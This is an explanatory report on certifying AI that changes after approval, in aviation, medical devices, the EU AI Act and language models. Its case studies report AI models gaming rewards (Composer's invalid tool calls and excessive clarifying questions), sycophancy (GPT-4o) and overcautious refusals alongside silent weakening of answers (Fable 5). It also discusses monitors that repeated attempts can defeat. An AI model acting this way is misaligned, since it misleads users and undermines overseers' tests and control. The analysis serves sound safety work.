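According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, engineers can still show that the code correctly carries out a neural network's arithmetic, but they can't trace the network's weights back to the aircraft's requirements. The usual failure analysis is also difficult to apply because it starts from a list of ways a component can fail, and engineers may be unable to identify the ways a network can fail.

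Tracing has limits for ordinary software too. Rushby cites earlier criticism that the guidelines establish whether software matches its requirements, not whether the aircraft is safe. The requirements for the A340's fuel computers were faulty, and even perfect tracing would only have linked the software back to them.

### The FAA's two categories

The first version of the FAA's roadmap, published in 2024, is a plan for developing approval methods and creates no new regulations. It calls frozen models "learned AI" and systems that use online learning "learning AI".

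A company can submit a learned system to the FAA for approval as part of an aircraft's design. It may then train a new version on recorded flight data and install it, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a company can update, and wants assurance methods that require less work for smaller changes. If flying conditions move outside the range the company originally considered, the FAA would handle the problem through its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service.

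A learning system produces too many versions for anyone to approve each one. The FAA concludes that the applicant would have to either assure the learning process or build assurance into the system's operation. The agency calls this a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example on active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

The FAA expects its present regulations to be adequate for learned systems. Whatever the technology, they require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to keep the risk from failures acceptable. But applicants lack an agreed method of showing that a network meets these requirements. The FAA acknowledges in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine-learning adviser, that traditional design assurance is not enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne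 Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

For now, the FAA works with companies one project at a time. It suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, it would consider the second-lowest of aviation's five assurance levels even for a system that could cause a loss of control. Companies can gain experience this way, but success on a small drone doesn't provide the evidence required for an airliner.

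### Europe's proposal and the unfinished joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship to the people using it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3).

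EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and cover Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. *Christmas Challenge*, a summary by the drone-industry site 120magl, lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic as exclusions. The second exclusion would rule out even a frozen network in the most critical roles.

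In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit online learning, because engineers can freeze a network trained this way before it is used in flight.

The joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give companies an agreed process for developing aviation systems that contain machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that month, gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with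 a new target of 31 December. The committee also plans a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Position on learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | First version published; not a regulation | Research topic |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; no final rule | Excluded |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Outside the first edition, which is for models trained before use |

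In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments on the EASA proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

None of these documents provides an accepted way for a company to certify a component that changes its weights in flight. The NF-15B flew with such a component, but it was a research aircraft with specially trained pilots and no passengers.

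EASA wants monitoring after approval. It suggests that authorities ask an applicant, among other things, how it will detect worsening performance and changes in the data. This monitoring can show that a network needs replacing, but it doesn't have to be able to take control from the network during a flight.

### ASTM F3269 and the unproven function

ASTM International, another standards body, published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. The first version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened the scope to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes how an aircraft can use a function too complex to assure by conventional means, within a system that limits what the function can do.

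The applicant has to do the following:

- develop the monitor, switch and backup with the rigour that the hazard demands, on the assumption that the unproven function may fail
- make sure that the monitor receives trustworthy inputs and fires early enough for the backup to work
- prevent the unproven function from disabling or corrupting the protection
- show that the backup can take over safely from the conditions in which the switch may occur, including the moment of transfer

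These are largely the assumptions of the Simplex theorem, turned into engineering tasks. An example from Slagel and colleagues shows how specific the second task can be. Two drones fly towards each other, and the backup moves one of them sideways. They must stay a distance D apart, either along the route or across it. If each flies at up to V, the backup accelerates sideways at A and the monitor checks every τ seconds, the backup must take over before the gap falls below

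D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Suppose D is 50 metres, V is 10 metres per second, A is 4 metres per second squared and the monitor checks twice a second. The sideways move takes 5 seconds and the monitor may be half a second late. The drones can close 110 metres in those 5.5 seconds, so the limit is 160 metres.

Now suppose an update lets the protected drone fly at 15 metres per second. The drones can then close 137.5 metres in the same 5.5 seconds, which leaves a gap of 22.5 metres instead of 50. The company could install the update safely if an assured component held the drone to its old top speed. Otherwise it would have to recalculate the monitor's limit.

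F3269 comes closest to a route for online learning, because its argument doesn't depend on the weights of the unproven function. But ASTM is not a regulator, so an applicant still has to persuade the authority to accept the standard for a particular aircraft. The authority may also object separately to a component that learns in flight.

### Planned updates to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

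A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. The device must keep its intended use.

One of the FDA's examples is software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies, and can release a new version if it passes the planned tests. Suppose the manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance. The manufacturer can't add this prediction under the same plan, however accurate it is, because the plan covered only detection. Doctors might treat a patient differently because of a forecast, and the FDA hasn't reviewed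 that use.

The details of a test can decide whether a version passes. Suppose the protocol requires 95% confidence that the software detects at least 90% of emergencies, tested on 400 recorded ones. A version that detects 376 of them (94%) passes, because the lower confidence limit on its true detection rate is about 92%, but one that detects 368 (92%) fails, because its lower limit is just under 90%.

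Repeated attempts can weaken even a strict test, just as they weaken a monitor that judges each proposed command separately. If the manufacturer tries twelve versions whose true detection rate is exactly 90%, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes can reach 46%. A sound protocol has to account for the number of attempts and should compare each version with the one originally authorised. If each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates could lower detection by 12 points.

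Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. To guard against a similar drift between products, Congress allowed new devices to be compared only with the version of the older device authorised before any planned changes.

The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. On paper, this leaves more room for learning in use than aviation rules do. But the manufacturer still has to specify how it will verify and validate the changes, which is much easier for a monthly release than for weights that change with every patient.

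### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the law's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

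The Act expressly allows systems to keep learning after sale. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation that supports the first assessment. The description must also explain how the system will continue to comply. An assessor could not check a description that said only "the model will improve with use".

The American and European rules would probably distinguish between the same two changes to the intensive-care software. Retraining it to reduce false alarms could be a planned change, while adding a forecast would alter its purpose. The rules differ more in who reviews the plan. In the United States, the FDA must authorise the plan before the manufacturer can use it. In Europe, an independent body checks many medical devices, but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including those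 used for job screening. In those cases, the same company can write the plan, judge it and decide whether a later change fits it.

The duty to monitor after sale partly compensates for this. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the system still complies. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner after a death. These duties help only if someone can detect the failure, and a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never find out.

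Under the original Act, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that would move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

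Aircraft are largely outside this system. The Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which amends aviation law, and EASA wrote its proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The exemption for planned changes is in a different part of the Act, so a manufacturer can't use it to get a learning autopilot approved. If EASA continues to exclude online learning, European aviation rules will be stricter than the general law.

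### Moving part of certification into operation

Rushby argued in 2008 that certification would have to change. Traditional certification requires the software and all its supporting evidence to be in final form. But engineers increasingly settle parts of a system's configuration when they assemble, load or even run it. An adaptive system can also create new behaviour in flight, which no inspector can examine in advance.

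Rushby would start with an *assurance case*, which sets out the safety claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Conventional standards leave much of that argument unstated. For example, they don't make clear whether the detailed tests of decisions in the code are meant to show that testing was thorough, that the requirements were good or that the code has no unintended functions. With an explicit argument, engineers can identify which claims and assumptions a monitor could check in flight. Rushby calls the idea "runtime certification" because the monitor would supply some of the evidence for certification during operation.

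Rushby would keep approval before deployment. The case for runtime certification is strongest after an event such as major structural damage, when the behaviour engineers approved for an intact aircraft may no longer work. Adaptation may then be the only way to keep flying, and a monitor can at least check that the adapted behaviour breaks no essential safety rule.

One objection to approving systems that keep changing is that an approval must rest on something fixed. If the weights have changed since the inspector examined them, it is unclear what the inspector approved. A regulator also needs someone to hold responsible, and the FAA insists that this is the designer unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. An alarm in flight may come too late for anyone to reconsider the approval, and the response to the alarm can itself be dangerous, as it was on the A300 whose displays went blank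 during a recovery.

Regulators can answer much of this objection by holding something other than the weights constant. The FDA fixes the intended use and the tests that each update must pass, while F3269 relies on a fixed monitor and backup. Rushby's proposal can work the same way, since evidence arrives during operation but the monitor, the response to an alarm and the limits on learning are settled beforehand. This approach doesn't help where nobody can write a requirement for the monitor to check, as with Goodloe's bluebird.

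Aviation regulators already license human pilots, who keep learning after they are approved. Goodloe discusses proposals to license learned components similarly, by testing them on the skills a human must demonstrate. But pilot licensing also relies on minimum ages, supervised experience and a mentor's judgement of how someone copes under pressure. Researchers don't understand these well enough to turn them into a test for software.

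The FAA's idea of recurrent certification resembles the regular checks that airline pilots must pass. Those checks work partly because a pilot changes slowly and a bad habit affects one cockpit at a time, but an operator could install a bad update across a whole fleet overnight. If each aircraft learned separately, each would need its own checks, often enough to catch a change before it caused harm.

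## Evidence from continually updated AI models

A large language model writes text in response to text, and an *agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or editing files. Developers replace or retrain these models every few weeks, and at least one developer does so every few hours. Most of the models don't change between updates, so developers can test each new version before release. Nobody can prove that a whole model is safe, partly because the models are far larger than today's verifiers can handle.

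The most detailed evidence comes from developers' accounts of what went wrong and what they changed. These accounts are selective, because companies have the most reason to explain failures their users have already noticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that passed its release checks and still had to be withdrawn. Those checks included:

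- automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation
- safety tests, mostly for direct harm by a malicious user
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff
- an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the model. Some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and decided to launch.

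The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

In Simplex terms, the previous version was the backup controller, and the staff who watched usage and feedback were the monitor. The rollback limited the damage to a few days, but a Simplex monitor has to act before harm occurs, and the staff could act only afterwards. A small trial can't make up for this, because it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an update gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including any such case. ChatGPT had 500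 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and if each had one conversation, there would be about 5,000 cases in a week.

The trial also had a flaw that more users would not have fixed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. Littlewood and Rushby warned about this kind of shared fault. The doubts of the staff testers, who did not depend on those ratings, were the best warning OpenAI had.

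Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up given right after a reply would miss consequences that may take months to appear, such as those of quitting a job on a chatbot's encouragement.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The new tests should catch this failure if it recurs. The promise to act on testers' impressions matters more for failures that nobody has thought to measure.

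### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version, and convert users' reactions into reward scores.
2. Adjust the model's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely.
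3. Run the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. Release it if the results are good.

Cursor's update cycle for Composer takes about five hours, so the company can release up to 34 versions a week. Each version is frozen while people use it, so this isn't quite online learning, but the schedule leaves very little time for re-verification. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These metrics track usefulness and would not reveal a security flaw that nobody noticed.

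Composer also learned to exploit a gap in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer therefore learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative score. Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks had a similar gap in their training record. In both cases, the solution was to keep the invalid command in the record and penalize it.

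Composer later learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, so the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulation to catch such tricks, and that each attempt works like a bug report. That is plausible for failures that users notice quickly, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if someone finds a security flaw after three months, Cursor may already have released more than 400 newer versions, any of which could have repeated the flaw.

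Frequent releases also give tests more chances to miss a serious fault. If 1% of new versions had a serious fault that the tests missed, and these faults were independent, a month of releases at full speed would have a 76% chance of including at least one such version. Cursor could undo a bad release quickly, but only after someone noticed it.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works much more like Simplex. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

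Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers that can switch a conversation from Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, to a weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless. The weaker model then keeps control for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, which makes this a latched monitor with a human release. If the user switches back while the original request is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again, which is a slow form of chatter.

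One of the original safeguards weakened the model's help with developing advanced language models without switching models or telling the user, according to Anthropic's launch documents, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reversed this policy after a backlash. Anthropic now lists a narrow set of these tasks among those that cause a visible switch. Hiding an intervention creates a safety risk of its own, because people who don't know that an answer is worse than usual have no reason to check it more carefully.

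Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, then retrained the classifier to allow more of them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects measurements from outside testers, including Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Here are the main figures:

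| Measure | Source of figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any fallback, at launch | Anthropic | under 5% |
| Tasks in a general index that fell back | Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
| Long agent tasks that the model refused | Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Vals AI | nearly 100% |
| Change in biology fallbacks after the August update | Anthropic | down about 85% in testing |

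The first four figures come from different mixtures of requests, so they don't contradict each other. The "under 5%" figure would badly mislead a company that wants an agent for laboratory work.

A fallback rate also differs from a false-alarm rate, because some fallbacks are correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifiers block some probably harmless requests by design, as a "safety margin". A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic reports that the original classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. That result is evidence that the monitor works on requests like those in the test, but it doesn't give the missed-detection rate in ordinary use, which is hard to measure because nobody knows how many requests were dangerous.

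When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even a very accurate monitor will be harmless. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the two-stage monitor in Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model checks the requests it flags. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the two stages together catch 97% of dangerous requests and wrongly block 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, they would block 970 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocked requests would be harmless.

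### Testing each part against the Simplex theorem

The Simplex theorem sets conditions on the plant, the safe set, the monitor and the backup but, by design, none on how the main controller chooses its commands. Fable 5 has a counterpart to each of these four parts, but none meets the theorem's conditions.

For a car, engineers can describe the *plant* well enough by the car's distance from the wall and its speed. The plant for a chatbot includes the person reading the answer and whatever that person does next. For an agent, it includes the computers and accounts the agent can reach. There is no agreed list of variables for either, so engineers can't write the equations the theorem requires.

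Without those equations, they can't calculate a *safe set*, the set of states from which the backup can recover. A classifier only separates kinds of request. If Fable 5 has already shown someone dangerous instructions, switching to a weaker model can't undo that. Flattery is even harder to handle this way, since no single message may be harmful and the damage may build up over weeks of conversation. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but this record doesn't let the company reverse harm that has already happened.

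Changing the *main controller* is supposed to require no change to the monitor, but Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Allowing the same answer to the same question can be more dangerous when a more capable model writes it. In the car example, the more capable model corresponds to a stronger motor. Retraining can also disrupt probes and other detectors that read the model's internal activity.

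The monitor is itself a learned model that Anthropic updates. Its June update made harmless coding requests more likely to trigger a switch, and its August update made harmless biology requests less likely to do so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may soon be out of date. Engineers who want to build up evidence across updates would normally hold the monitor constant, but here both the monitor and the model change.

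The most interesting mismatch is the backup, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has not proved to behave safely. Anthropic uses this weaker model because it can't give a malicious user as much help. That is a reasonable argument about misuse, since the harm is limited to what the weaker model makes possible, and people can already use that model. The argument is poor when applied to mistakes, because the weaker model is more likely to misread a blood test. The August update was partly meant to reduce fallbacks on questions about lab results and symptoms.

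Refusing to answer isn't proven safe either. Like a robotaxi stopping in the road, it is safe only in some situations. If someone asks whether two medicines they have just taken are dangerous together, a refusal could delay treatment.

### Switching during a long task

In Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 sometimes replaced Fable 5 partway through a task, and the change was recorded only in a separate log. The agent passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those that involved a switch. These were different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching. If 35% of tasks had involved a switch, the overall pass rate would have been about 21%, not the reported 22%, so the figures are probably not all based on the same tasks.

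Interrupting an agent can have worse consequences than a lower score. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database, deleting each record from the old one after copying it. If a classifier stops the agent halfway, neither database is complete, and the shop may be unable to fill orders. If a weaker model takes over instead, it has to finish a job that it might have planned differently and may not understand.

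Databases partly solve this problem with a *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent could copy everything first, have the copy checked, and only then delete the old records. If the agent were stopped before the deletion, the shop's old system would still work. Black-Box Simplex uses the same idea by accepting a new plan only if the plan ends in a state that is safe indefinitely.

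This works for actions that software can undo, but not for a sent email or a cleared payment. The artificial pancreas had the same limitation with insulin. For actions that can't be undone, the monitor has to check before the agent acts, and a person may need to approve the step.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Developers' accounts leave out whatever the developers didn't notice or chose not to publish. In late 2026, the leading companies began letting outside researchers examine their work from the inside, an arrangement called embedded assessment.

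Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version shortly before release could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. When a model changes every few weeks, there is another reason to examine the company's process: findings about how it trains and tests its models remain useful until that process changes, even though findings about one version's weights may not hold after the next update.

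OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, or those of their successors, and examine whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A similar question about test coverage mattered in April 2025, when the tests worked as intended but none measured flattery.

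The pilots are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. Anthropic had made a similar pledge before Altman did.

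GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuity matters more than depth here, since a single six-week visit may cover only one or two versions of a model. But even a permanent assessor is no substitute for a runtime monitor, because a quarterly report comes too late to stop a harmful conversation, though it can get a bad test replaced.

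### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than tests and assessors can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a family of methods with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
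- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

This is a design-time proof on a larger scale. In Rushby's notation, the world model supplies the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, and the specification is the requirement R. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of harm is below one in a million if the world model is right.

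The verifier can check a plan or a small program that a large model produces instead of analysing the model's weights, so developers can update the model without voiding the guarantee. For example, the car might be eight metres from the wall, with a world model that gives the strength of the brakes only as a range from 0.8 to 1. An AI planner proposes to approach at 3.7 metres per second. The car could stop in time with perfect brakes, but the limit with the weakest brakes is about 3.6, so the verifier rejects the plan, whichever version of the planner produced it.

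Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. "Do not harm people" isn't a mathematical statement, and every attempt to make it one leaves something out. This problem is small in Goodloe's bluebird example but much bigger for a chatbot that must not encourage bad decisions.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anyone has. Proving that an AI system's advice will not damage someone's health, for example, would need a model of the human body and data about that person.

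Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters point out that engineers already depend on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. A world model needs to be accurate, or cautious, only about what matters for the requirement. Developers can also start with narrow uses, where a specification only has to exclude particular harms, not capture everything people value. AI can help write the models and specifications, which have been too expensive to produce by hand.

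These replies work much better for some requirements than for others. Consider two that a developer might want to prove about an assistant:

1. It never deletes a file outside the project folder.
2. It never leaves a user with worse judgement after a month of conversation.

For the first, the world model describes how the operating system handles files, which engineers can write down and test. The second needs a model of how people respond to praise and persuasion, and a measure of good judgement. A cautious world model that allowed for every way a person might react wouldn't help, because the verifier would then reject almost every answer.

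*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* takes a middle position on vehicles and robots. It recommends explicit world models made of objects, positions and rules, but warns that the link between these symbols and what the sensors detect is often incomplete in open surroundings. A component should therefore be able to report "unknown", and the rest of the system should treat the world model as possibly wrong. This precaution requires a runtime monitor to check the world model and a backup for when the check fails.

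### Cheap proofs and the assumptions behind them

AI models now write machine-checked proofs at scale. This removes much of the work that used to discourage engineers from verifying software and from changing software they had already verified. A team that once verified a monitor and then left it unchanged for years could have an AI model verify it again after every change.

Engineers don't have to trust the model that writes the proof, because a small program checks each step. This arrangement resembles Simplex, in which a simple, trusted component decides whether to use the output of an unproven one. Repeated attempts by a main controller can eventually get an unsafe action past a statistical monitor, but a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, no matter how many the model submits.

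This holds only while the theorem stays the same. If the AI model also writes the requirement, it can succeed by making the requirement easier to meet. Suppose a developer asks for a program that lists the files an agent may delete, with a proof that every file on the list is inside the project folder. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement but is useless. Composer's clarifying questions show that a trained model can find this kind of solution without anyone intending it to.

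The assumptions can also fail less obviously, by contradicting each other. Suppose one assumption is that the car's brakes always deliver at least 1, and another is that the road is wet and no car on it can brake harder than 0.8. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI model could prove that the car stops within a centimetre from any speed, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

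*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking AI-generated specifications for contradictory assumptions, and checking that they match the system's requirements and observed behaviour. Finding one concrete case that satisfies every assumption rules out a contradiction. It doesn't rule out an assumption that is consistent with the others but false, such as a wrong figure for the brakes, which only a test of the brakes will reveal.

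For language models, proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for the ordinary software around the model. Nobody can state formally what Fable 5's biology classifier should block, so a developer can't prove that its decisions are correct. The developer could, however, prove things about the code that acts on those decisions. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes flag a request after the answer has begun to appear, so the developer couldn't prove that users never see any of the answer to a flagged request, but could prove that no further text from Fable 5 appears after the flag. An AI model might write that proof in minutes, but someone would still have to decide whether the text already on the screen was safe to show.
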